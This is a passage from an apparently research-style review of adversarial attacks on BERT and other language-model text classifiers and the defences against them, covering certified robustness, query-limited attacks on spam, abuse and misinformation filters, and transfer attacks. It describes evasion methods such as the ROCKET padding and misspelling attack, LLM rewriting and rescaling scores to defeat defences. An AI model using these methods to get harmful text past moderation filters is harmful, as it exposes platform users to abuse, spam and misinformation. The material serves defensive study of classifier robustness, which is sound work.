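Here v(x) contains the starting vectors of the text's tokens, δ is a shift added to them, and ε limits the size of the shift. Vectors, like pixels, can change by tiny amounts, so the program can follow the gradient to a harmful shift without searching through words. FreeLB, a method from 2020, takes several gradient steps for each batch of texts and uses the gradients from every step to update the weights. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with three steps takes about three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

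The weakness is that a shifted vector usually does not belong to any word. Raina, Tan and colleagues note that other researchers blame this for the methods' limited success. Two later methods, ASCC and DNE, therefore allow only mixtures of the vectors of a word and its synonyms, but this does not seem to have helped much. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) list BERT's accuracy on IMDB after TextFooler attacks as 10.3% with ordinary training, 29.0% with FreeLB, 28.0% with DNE and 19.4% with ASCC. A revised version of FreeLB reached 45.3%.

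### A vote over altered copies

Hauser and colleagues added a second step to their augmentation, which runs when the classifier is in use. The program makes eight copies of each incoming text. In each copy, it replaces a random 40% of the words with random neighbours from TextFooler's table, again ignoring words like "the". The classifier processes all eight copies, and the program adds up their logits and chooses the class with the highest total. An attacker's chosen word will be missing from some copies, and in the others the words around it will have changed.

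On AG News, augmentation had already cut TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 52.37%, and the vote cut it further to 3.93%. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 93.84%, compared with 94.57% for ordinary BERT. On Yelp, TextFooler's success rate fell to 4.37%. The restricted version of BERT-Attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on both datasets.

The vote works well only with the augmentation. Without it, the vote still cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 10.3%, but accuracy on unaltered texts fell to 87.9%, because ordinary BERT performs poorly when 40% of the words change. The number of copies matters less. Four copies corrected 92.1% of the altered news items that had misled the augmented classifier, and 32 copies corrected 93.0%.

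These results make the defence look stronger than it is. The defender used the same word table and similarity limit as the attacks. More importantly, Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks against the classifier without the vote, and only afterwards applied the vote to the texts that had succeeded. A real attacker would query the whole system and keep searching until the vote gave the wrong answer.

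### Attackers who query the vote

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this gap but still expect the vote to be hard to attack, because its randomness makes it difficult to find the words worth replacing. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest test. It compares RoBERTa classifiers that vote over copies of a text with 90% of the words deleted against RanMASK, an earlier method that masks the words instead. After every query, each attack received the result of a vote over 100 copies. The table gives accuracy before and after each attack.

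| Classifier | AG News: before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 94.5% | 22.1% | 29.0% | 94.8% | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| Random masking | 91.7% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 86.9% | 53.0% | 52.4% |
| Random deletion | 92.0% | 56.1% | 54.4% | 87.9% | 54.0% | 55.3% |

Voting helps, but TextFooler still succeeded on 39% of the AG News items that the deletion vote had classified correctly. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers counted any attack that ran past ten minutes as a failure. Hauser and colleagues' vote uses synonyms and fewer copies, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but an attacker who queries it would probably succeed far more often than 4% of the time. The attacker could also exploit the vote's randomness by sending a borderline message several times, since only one attempt has to get through.

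### False gains from distorted confidence

A defence can also seem to work because it hinders the attack program's search. If changing a word barely changes the probability of the correct label, the search stalls, even though altered texts that the classifier would mislabel still exist.

Raina, Tan and colleagues produced this effect on purpose, by dividing the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

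p_c = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T)

Suppose the restaurant review has a logit of 4 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and one replacement lowers the 4 to 3. With T = 1, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.982 to 0.953, and the attacker knows the replacement is promising. With T = 0.1, both probabilities round to 1 even at twelve decimal places. Dividing by T never changes which class has the highest logit, so the classifier gives the same answers and cannot have become more robust.

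Some training methods cause the same distortion by accident. The researchers traced it to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients during training. This normalisation left a DeBERTa classifier almost 100% confident in nearly all its answers, whether right or wrong.

An attacker who can obtain the logits can undo the distortion by collecting some labelled texts, finding the temperature at which the probabilities best fit the labels, and running the attack on the rescaled scores. The attacker then gives the resulting texts to the original classifier. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy on MR film reviews after the TextFooler attack.

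| Classifier | Ordinary attack | Attack with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary training, confidence raised on purpose | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Danskin descent (a form of adversarial training) | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| Shifted vectors with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |

The apparent gains almost entirely disappear. If a service hides its logits, the attacker cannot rescale them but can still prepare the texts on a different classifier. In the researchers' tests, texts prepared this way also reduced the accuracy of an overconfident classifier, though not as much as rescaling did.

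Raising the temperature during training can produce real gains. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so the logits must be further apart to fit the labels. Training with T = 200 raised after-attack accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, measured with rescaled scores, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by one point. The gain was modest, but it also appeared under attacks that the training had not used.

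The result casts some doubt on the highest figure in Bouri and Saoud's comparison. Their own method adds a penalty to the training loss that limits how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes. With BERT supplying the word vectors for another network, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.1% to 90.6% under TextFooler. The penalty may have made the classifier more stable, but it may also have made the scores vary too little to guide the attack. They did not test an attack with rescaled scores, which could distinguish between these explanations.

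### Interval bounds

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. Certification is meant to prove that none exists within a stated set of changes.

In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues applied a method called interval bound propagation to synonyms. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain how it works. For each word, the program looks up the vectors of all permitted synonyms and records the lowest and highest value of every entry. These ranges form a box that contains all the synonyms. The program then calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer. If a layer multiplies its input by W and adds b, and the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

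W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. For example, if an entry lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the layer multiplies it by −2 and adds 1, the output lies between 0 and 0.8. If the lowest possible final score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no combination of synonyms can change the answer. One such calculation covers all 10^38 versions of a 40-word text.

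The drawback is that the boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word, and the ranges tend to widen with every layer. The network has to train with these bounds to keep them useful, which lowers accuracy on unaltered text. In Bouri and Saoud's tests on IMDB, a CNN trained this way classified 81.7% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 89.7% after ordinary training. Under the PWWS attack, it classified 75.9% correctly, compared with 0.6% for the ordinary CNN.

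Hauser and colleagues say that such methods do not scale to large models, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that adapted them to transformers. That work used shapes that fit the synonyms more closely than boxes do. Interval bounds also require the text's length to stay fixed, so they do not cover inserted or deleted words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method covers insertions and deletions, but only for convolutional networks that process characters. It certified 38.8% of AG News items against one changed character and 13.9% against two.

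### Random masking with a guarantee

A vote over random copies can also give a guarantee, and it works with any classifier, including BERT. Take a text of 40 words, and suppose that every copy keeps four random words and masks the other 36. An attacker changes two words. The chance that a copy keeps neither of them is

(36 × 35) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.81

In those copies, the altered text looks exactly like the original, so the classifier must give the same answer. The attacker can influence only the other 19% of copies, so the correct class can lose at most 0.19 of the vote. With two classes, a vote share above about 0.69 is therefore safe against any change to any two words.

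In general, for a text of n words with k kept, a vote share s is safe against r changed words if

s − (1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)) > ½

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Three changed words require a share of about 0.78 in the example, and five require 0.93. Seven changed words would affect more than half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote is safe against no more than six.

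The proof holds for any classifier and any way the attacker chooses the words, but it requires the vote share. The program has to estimate that share because a long text has too many possible copies to classify. Huang, Marchant and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the answer and another 4,000 to estimate the shares, and their guarantees hold with 95% confidence.

Masking does not cover insertions, because an added word changes the text's length. Deleting words at random solves this, since a copy that loses the added word is one that the original text could also have produced. If the program deletes each word with probability p, and the top two classes have vote shares s₁ and s₂, the answer is safe against r insertions, deletions or replacements, where r is the largest whole number that satisfies

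p^r ≥ 1 − (s₁ − s₂) / 2

With p = 0.9, a unanimous vote again gives r = 6.

A classifier can work with a tenth of the words in a text. On spam emails, which averaged 228 words, RoBERTa classified 97.8% correctly with random deletion, compared with 98.0% on complete texts, presumably because spam contains many signs that it is spam. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. A sentiment label can depend on a single adjective. If deletion removes "good" from "Poor service aside, the meal was good" but keeps "poor", the remaining words suggest the wrong label.

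### Certified and measured accuracy

A classifier's true robustness lies between the certified value and the value measured under attack, and the gap between them is still large. The measured value may be too high because a better search might find more errors, and the certified value may be too low because the proof assumes that every affected copy switches to the wrong class.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, improved the deletion method by removing a larger share of the words from longer texts. They compared it with fixed deletion, masking and FreeLB, all using RoBERTa. The table gives the average number of changed words each method certified and its accuracy after two attacks on 200 texts from each dataset.

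| Method | IMDB: words certified | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Spam: words certified | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | none | 10.0% | 6.0% | none | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Random masking | 2.3 | 43.0% | 53.5% | 5.1 | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Fixed deletion | 2.4 | 53.0% | 58.0% | 5.0 | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Adaptive deletion | 2.9 | 48.5% | 57.5% | 6.3 | 94.0% | 94.0% |

On IMDB, the certificates cover two or three words, but TextFooler changed about 13 words in a long review in Jin and colleagues' original test. The certificates therefore don't guarantee most of the accuracy that survives the attacks. Adaptive deletion certified the most words but did no better than fixed deletion against the attacks, and with so few texts, any difference between them could be chance.

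The spam results are more encouraging. Voting barely reduced accuracy, and the classifiers still labelled about 94% of emails correctly after either attack. A version that tunes the deletion rate for each range of text lengths certified an average of 12.4 words, with 96.9% accuracy on unaltered emails. FreeLB was much weaker against both attacks on spam. On IMDB, however, it did somewhat better than the voting methods against CLARE, with 73.5% accuracy compared with 66.5% to 68.0%.

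The main drawback is computing time. On a powerful graphics processor, certifying one email took about two to four seconds with the deletion methods and 14 seconds with masking. A service that needs only the vote, without a certificate, could use far fewer copies, as the attack experiments did.

Higher certified figures in recent papers need careful interpretation. Bouri and Saoud (2025) report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points higher than with interval bounds. Both numbers match their results for an LSTM under PSO, an ordinary attack, so the 84.3% seems to be measured accuracy rather than a proven minimum. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method by also limiting how quickly the network's sensitivity changes, and report 90.7% on a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers. In the 2025 paper, such networks classified only about 73% of the unaltered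 Yahoo! questions correctly. Certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so either the new networks are much more accurate or the 90.7% measures something else. The researchers have derived the 2026 method only for LSTMs and CNNs, not for transformers such as BERT.

### Changes outside the guarantee

A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a message while changing most of its words, far more than a limit of two or even twelve allows. These proofs therefore don't cover the rewriting attacks that use large language models. Look-alike characters count as ordinary word changes, since a word with one Cyrillic letter is a different word. But an attacker can exceed the limit by putting a look-alike in every word, without making the text look any different.

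The guarantee also covers edits that should change the label. Replacing "good" with "bad" is a single edit, so if a classifier certified against one-word edits correctly calls "the meal was good" positive, it must also call "the meal was bad" positive. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for sameness of meaning. Interval bounds over a list of synonyms avoid most of this problem, but they protect only against substitutes on the list, and an attacker with a masked language model can use any word that fits the context.

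## What this means for classifiers in use

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker could see the classifier's scores, try hundreds of versions of a text and stop as soon as one worked. The fifth premise is that an attacker can do much the same to a deployed service. Whether that is true depends on what the classifier is used for, what it reveals, and how many attempts the service allows before closing the account.

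### What different attackers need

| Filter | What the altered text must still do | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and fraud | Get someone to click, reply or pay | The recipient |
| Abuse | Hurt or threaten its target | The target, other users, sometimes a moderator |
| False news | Convince readers | The public, sometimes fact-checkers |
| Fake reviews | Pass as a customer's honest opinion | Shoppers |
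| Leaks of confidential data | Pass on the secret | An accomplice |

Clumsy changes are a bigger problem for an attacker who writes fake reviews or false news stories, because these have to seem genuine. An insult still hurts if its spelling is odd, and an accomplice will accept a message with almost any wording.

Attackers usually learn only whether their text got through. A spammer can send a message to their own inbox, and a social network user can check whether a post appears. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) write in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, but that European regulation may change this. Companies also use classifiers to screen what people write to chatbots, which raises the same questions about access, limits and review.

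### The case against imperceptibility

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that most research on altered text has little to do with security. Of the eleven attack papers they list, only three tested a task such as detecting fake news or hate speech. The rest used tasks like classifying film reviews and news topics, where few people have a reason to evade the classifier.

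In their view, a real attacker wants to get past the filter and still get the malicious meaning across. The attacker sees only the filter's decisions, cannot send hundreds of versions and probably knows nothing about language models. It therefore matters most that the attack succeeds, preserves the meaning and needs few queries. Keeping the changes small and the grammar correct is less important. For example, someone who wants to call a person foolish can write "foo lish" and be understood.

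Researchers have made the same objection to work on images. In a paper summarised in the forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, they could not find "a compelling example that required indistinguishability".

To test their view, Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, a set of ten datasets covering unreliable news, fake reviews, abuse, spam and confidential information. They also wrote a simple attack called ROCKET, which needs no language model:

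1. It adds harmless words that suit the task, such as "Reuters" before and after an unreliable news article or "peace" after an abusive message.
2. It picks a few words of the original at random and damages their spelling, for example by adding a space, dropping a letter or replacing "l" with "1".
3. It submits the result and continues with other words until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

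The table gives the attack success rate and the average number of queries for ROCKET and several older attacks on BERT classifiers that returned only a label.

| Texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET | Queries, BERT-Attack | Queries, ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 0.4% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 3,967 | 300 |
| Satirical news (SATNews) | 2.9% | 30.6% | 4.4% | 5,102 | 324 |
| Unverified reviews (Amazon-LB) | 9.0% | 43.0% | 38.7% | 1,625 | 219 |
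| Computer-written reviews (CGFake) | 18.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 401 | 37 |
| Hateful tweets (HSOL) | 10.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% | 139 | 19 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw2018) | 12.5% | 40.4% | 64.2% | 451 | 79 |
| Spam emails (SpamAssassin) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 4,336 | 60 |
| Spam emails (Enron) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.5% | 2,955 | 57 |
| Confidential emails (EDENCE) | 23.9% | 90.3% | 84.5% | 141 | 21 |
| Confidential emails (FAS) | 17.4% | 92.4% | 82.0% | 306 | 53 |

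BERT-Attack and ROCKET each beat the other on five datasets, but ROCKET needed at most about a sixth as many queries. It also preserved the meaning far better. Annotators rated how much of the malicious content survived, from 0 (none) to 2 (all). On abuse, ROCKET averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. Most of BERT-Attack's successes on abuse were therefore probably texts that were no longer abusive and that the filter was right to let through.

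ROCKET's attack on abuse detection is crude, and almost all of the change comes from padding rather than damaged spelling. It added the word "peace" 180 times to hateful tweets that averaged only 14 words. The added words and spaces account for 1,080 of the 1,083 characters in the average edit distance. The result would not fit into an ordinary tweet of 280 characters, and a simple rule against repeated words would catch it. The padding probably also explains why ROCKET lowered the perplexity of these texts by 98%, since a word that has already appeared a hundred times in a row is very easy to predict. Chen and colleagues suspect that the perplexity fell because language models have learned from a lot of informal writing.

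Still, the results support their main point that a person without technical knowledge or a masked language model can write abuse that gets past a BERT classifier and that the target will fully understand.

The spam results are a problem for the fifth premise. No attack in the experiment succeeded on more than 6.5% of the spam emails, even with thousands of queries. The tests with deleted words showed that long spam emails contain many signs that they are spam. The fixed spelling changes that Hummel and colleagues tried on text messages got no spam through. But the look-alike characters that Salman and colleagues tested got most spam messages past their BERT filter without any search.

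Chen and colleagues also tested the word-frequency detector of Mozes and colleagues on six of the datasets. Depending on the dataset, it caught 2% to 35% of ROCKET's texts and 6% to 44% of BERT-Attack's. The BERT-Attack result supports the fourth premise, but only for this detector, which was also weak against BAE. The more effective detectors might do better.

### Where readers still matter

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. They want researchers to give naturalness a lower priority but still consider it. This ranking seems wrong for text that has to persuade people. A phishing email padded with stray symbols may reach the inbox, but the recipient will be less likely to trust it.

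Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, treat changes that people notice as no real threat to a system that people check. Judging by their survey, many of the texts that get past the classifier would be no use to an attacker who needs to persuade readers, because readers would find them suspicious or the changes would have altered their meaning.

How much human review helps depends on which texts the moderators see. If the classifier chooses what they check, they will see a text that it wrongly accepts only if a user reports it or the service also checks a sample of accepted texts, however odd the text looks. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using the classifier to decide what moderators should read first instead of letting it make the final decision. That is safer than fully automatic removal, but an attack that lowers a text's score also moves it down the queue. Moderators also cannot read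 everything that a detector of altered texts flags, because nearly all of its alarms would be false when few texts are altered.

### Credibility filters without a query limit

Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark called BODEGA for filters that classify text as credible or not. Its four tasks are to recognise articles from strongly partisan sources, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the accompanying evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that start with a rumour. They ran eight attacks on an LSTM, BERT and two versions of Gemma, an open language model from Google. The attacks had access to the classifiers' scores and could use unlimited queries.

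BODEGA doesn't reject texts that fall below a similarity threshold. Each text gets the score

confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

where confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to compare sentences, and character similarity from the edit distance. A high average therefore requires an attack to succeed often and with small changes.

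BERT-Attack had the highest average on three of the four tasks. In one example, it tried 26 versions of a sentence before changing "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left", which made the LSTM stop recognising the sentence as propaganda. The change alters the logic of the sentence but keeps the loaded word "hysteria", so the label should stay the same.

The researchers also examined the 20 highest-scoring texts that BERT-Attack produced against the LSTM on each of the four tasks. In 14 of these 80 texts, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of the 14 were rumour threads and only one was a partisan article. A news article repeats its message, so one wrong word matters little, but the replies in a thread rarely repeat the original post. The share of texts with such changes is probably higher among all successful texts,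 because the researchers examined only the best-scoring ones.

A later competition used an extended version of BODEGA. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) reports that the best entries replaced words one at a time with suggestions from a language model. They often changed the meaning of the whole phrase, and the automatic similarity measures agreed poorly with human judgement.

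### What a limit on submissions does

Przybyła and colleagues then repeated the BODEGA tests with at most 50 queries per text. Social networks do not publish their posting limits, but estimates range from 10 to 100 posts a day. The table compares BERT-Attack's success rate with and without the query limit, and also includes two attacks that suit the limit better. The first is BERT-Attack without its ranking step, so it tries the words in random order. In the second, an open language model with seven billion parameters rewrites parts of the text.

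| Texts | Average length in words | BERT-Attack, no limit | Queries, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | Random order, 50 queries | Rewriting, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 72% | 76 | 35% | 35% | 56% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 83% | 153 | 31% | 17% | 64% |
| Rumour threads | 320 | 62% | 860 | 5% | 6% | 17% |
| Partisan news | 709 | 90% | 910 | 0% | 11% | 30% |

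The comparison is only approximate, because the figures without a limit are averages over all four classifiers, while those with a limit are for BERT alone. All the figures count any change of label, including changes from "credible" to "not credible", which would not help a propagandist.

The effect on long texts is too large for these differences to explain. BERT-Attack uses one query per word to rank the words by importance. On a long news article, it uses up its 50 queries before it tries any replacements. Skipping the ranking raises the success rate on news articles, but only to 11%.

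The rewriting attack makes better use of its queries because each one can test several changes at once. For example, the language model might turn "rise of food prices" into "surge in food prices" and "discontent" into "unease" in the same sentence. A more careful variant tests these changes separately and in combination, keeping the five most promising versions at each step. It succeeded less often than whole rewrites on all four tasks (39% on propaganda and 19% on partisan news) but usually stayed closer to the original.

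Two linguists compared a sample of the rewriting attack's texts with those of the best word-replacement attack, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged that the rewriting attack preserved meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. The two attacks were closer on naturalness, and the linguists preferred word replacement for claims with evidence. Language models also tend to replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms, which makes the rewriting attack less useful for spreading abuse.

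Even these tests favor the attacker, who could see the classifier's scores. Przybyła and colleagues say they kept this access partly to avoid publishing a tool that attackers could use directly.

Account bans make the search harder still. In the Yelp experiment, where reviews averaged 157 words, BERT-Attack needed 273 queries per review. At 50 submissions a day, a search of that length would take roughly five to six days. For a 157-word review, the ranking step alone accounts for 157 of the queries, and the filter would still reject the text in nearly all of them. If the service closes an account after three rejections, the attacker would need more than 50 accounts before replacing the first word. Without scores, most of these queries would also be wasted, because the answer would almost always be "rejected".

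A spammer who finds one version that gets through can send it to a million people, so a week of work may be worthwhile because the effort per message is small. Somebody who wants to insult a stranger once doesn't have that incentive. Attackers who target the same classifier repeatedly can also learn which changes tend to work and need fewer queries for later texts. Frequent updates to the classifier may make that knowledge useless, though.

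### Preparing the text on another model

An attacker can avoid the limits by searching on their own computer and sending only the finished text to the service. This is easiest if the service uses a publicly available classifier without further training, like some of the spam filters that Salman and colleagues tested. The attacker can then download the same classifier, inspect its weights and run as many queries as they like.

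If the classifier is private, the attacker has to train a substitute and hope that the two make the same mistakes. This approach worked much better on short entailment sentences than on long reviews, with both TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

The table gives the success rates of the attacks that Bethany and colleagues prepared on their own RoBERTa classifier and then tried on four fact-checking systems.

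| Attack on the substitute | ICL | Verifact | Perplexity | ClaimBuster (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 26.6% |
| TextFooler | 3.1% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 23.9% |
| TextBugger (characters and words) | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 10.8% |

These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve, since the attacker could run far more than ten queries per claim on their own classifier. Using that substitute, the attacker should also be able to predict the behavior of a filter that judges only wording much better than that of systems that look for evidence.

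Attacks can transfer to a large language model more successfully when they are designed to do so. *TF-Attack* (2024) reports that altered film reviews reduced ChatGPT's accuracy on IMDB to 68.6%, even though the alterations were not tailored to ChatGPT. For comparison, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT classifies about 91% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly.

Even a low transfer rate may be enough if the attacker can prepare several versions of a message. If each version has a chance t of getting through, and the chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of n versions succeeds is

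1 − (1 − t)^n

At CLARE's 3.9% success rate against ICL, the chance that at least one of ten versions succeeds is about 33%. At its 26.6% rate against ClaimBuster, the chance is about 95%. The true figures would be lower, because versions of the same message tend to fail together. But many services allow well over ten submissions a day, so a limit that stops a direct search gives much less protection against someone who submits several versions.

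### What real offenders do

The experiments above are simulations. Przybyła and colleagues point out that attacking a real platform with misinformation would be illegal in most countries and could cause harm, so researchers have no obvious alternative.

The recorded examples of real behaviour mostly involve simple spelling changes or added irrelevant words. Chen and colleagues reproduce five posts from Chinese social media that people had altered to get past a filter. Three contain replaced, deleted or inserted characters, and two contain irrelevant words. For *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online. The collection shows how people disguise words, but some of them may have been joking or mistyping rather than evading a filter.

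Political campaigns have also tampered with the sources that fact-checkers rely on. *Fact-Saboteurs* describes an organised campaign on Wikipedia that lasted almost a decade, as well as editors who deleted political scandals. In one case, somebody changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". This was a word substitution, but a person made it by hand and intended to change the meaning.

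None of these cases involves an offender using a masked language model to choose words. Chen and colleagues think such attacks are unlikely in practice because they take expertise and many queries. This is plausible, but they infer it from the difficulty of the attacks, not from a count of real cases. Any collection of known cases will also contain too few word substitutions, because a well-chosen synonym is harder to recognise as evasion than a misspelled insult. Chatbots have since made expertise less necessary, because anybody can ask one to reword a message. This makes rewriting more likely, but it doesn't give offenders more reason to use masked language models.

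### Replacing BERT with a large language model

Platforms disclose little about their filters, so it is unclear which moderation services still used BERT-type models in 2025 and 2026 and which had moved to large language models. The download figures show that encoders are still widely used, but not what they are used for.

BODEGA tests whether such a move would help against the same attacks. The table gives the score of the most successful attack on each classifier, counting only texts that the classifier recognised as not credible before the attack. A higher score means the classifier is more vulnerable.

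| Texts | LSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claims with evidence | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumour threads | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

BERT was less vulnerable than the LSTM, which had no pre-training, on all four tasks, and less vulnerable than either version of Gemma on three of them. Przybyła and colleagues emphasise the largest of these gaps, on claims with evidence, where the best attack scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT. But the difference was bigger still on partisan news, where the larger Gemma was far more robust than BERT. Replacing BERT with Gemma would therefore make a service more or less robust depending on the task.

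When Przybyła and colleagues limited the attacks to 50 queries, they again found that the Gemma classifiers were not necessarily more robust than BERT. Both versions of Gemma are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

The three newer systems that Bethany and colleagues tested combine larger models with a web search. Direct rewriting worked much better against them than transferred word substitutions did. Most of the successful rewrites came within the first four of ten attempts, so a stricter limit on submissions would not have prevented most of them.

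Bethany and colleagues suggest that more accurate systems are harder to attack. Perplexity, the most accurate of the three at 86%, was the most robust, but Verifact was more vulnerable than ICL despite being more accurate (82% compared with 71%). None of the three was very accurate to begin with. About 85% of the claims in the dataset were false, so calling every claim false would have been more accurate than Verifact and ICL and nearly as accurate as Perplexity.

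When GPT-4o simplified the rewritten claims before they were checked, the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 11% on ICL, from 40% to 21% on Verifact and from 20% to 10% on Perplexity. An attacker who tested each rewrite with a similar simplifier might succeed more often.

Large language models also give attackers more targets. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) notes that an attacker can target the text a model receives, weaknesses in its judgement, or the way a service uses its answer. If the model works as an agent, its planning, searches, tools and memory also become targets.

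A service could use both kinds of model, with a cheap encoder for most messages and a large language model for those the encoder is unsure about. Texts that only just mislead the encoder would often be among those passed on. The second model would probably catch many of them, because word substitutions rarely transferred to the newer fact-checking systems. An attacker could avoid this second check by continuing until the encoder gave the wrong label with high confidence, but that would take more queries.
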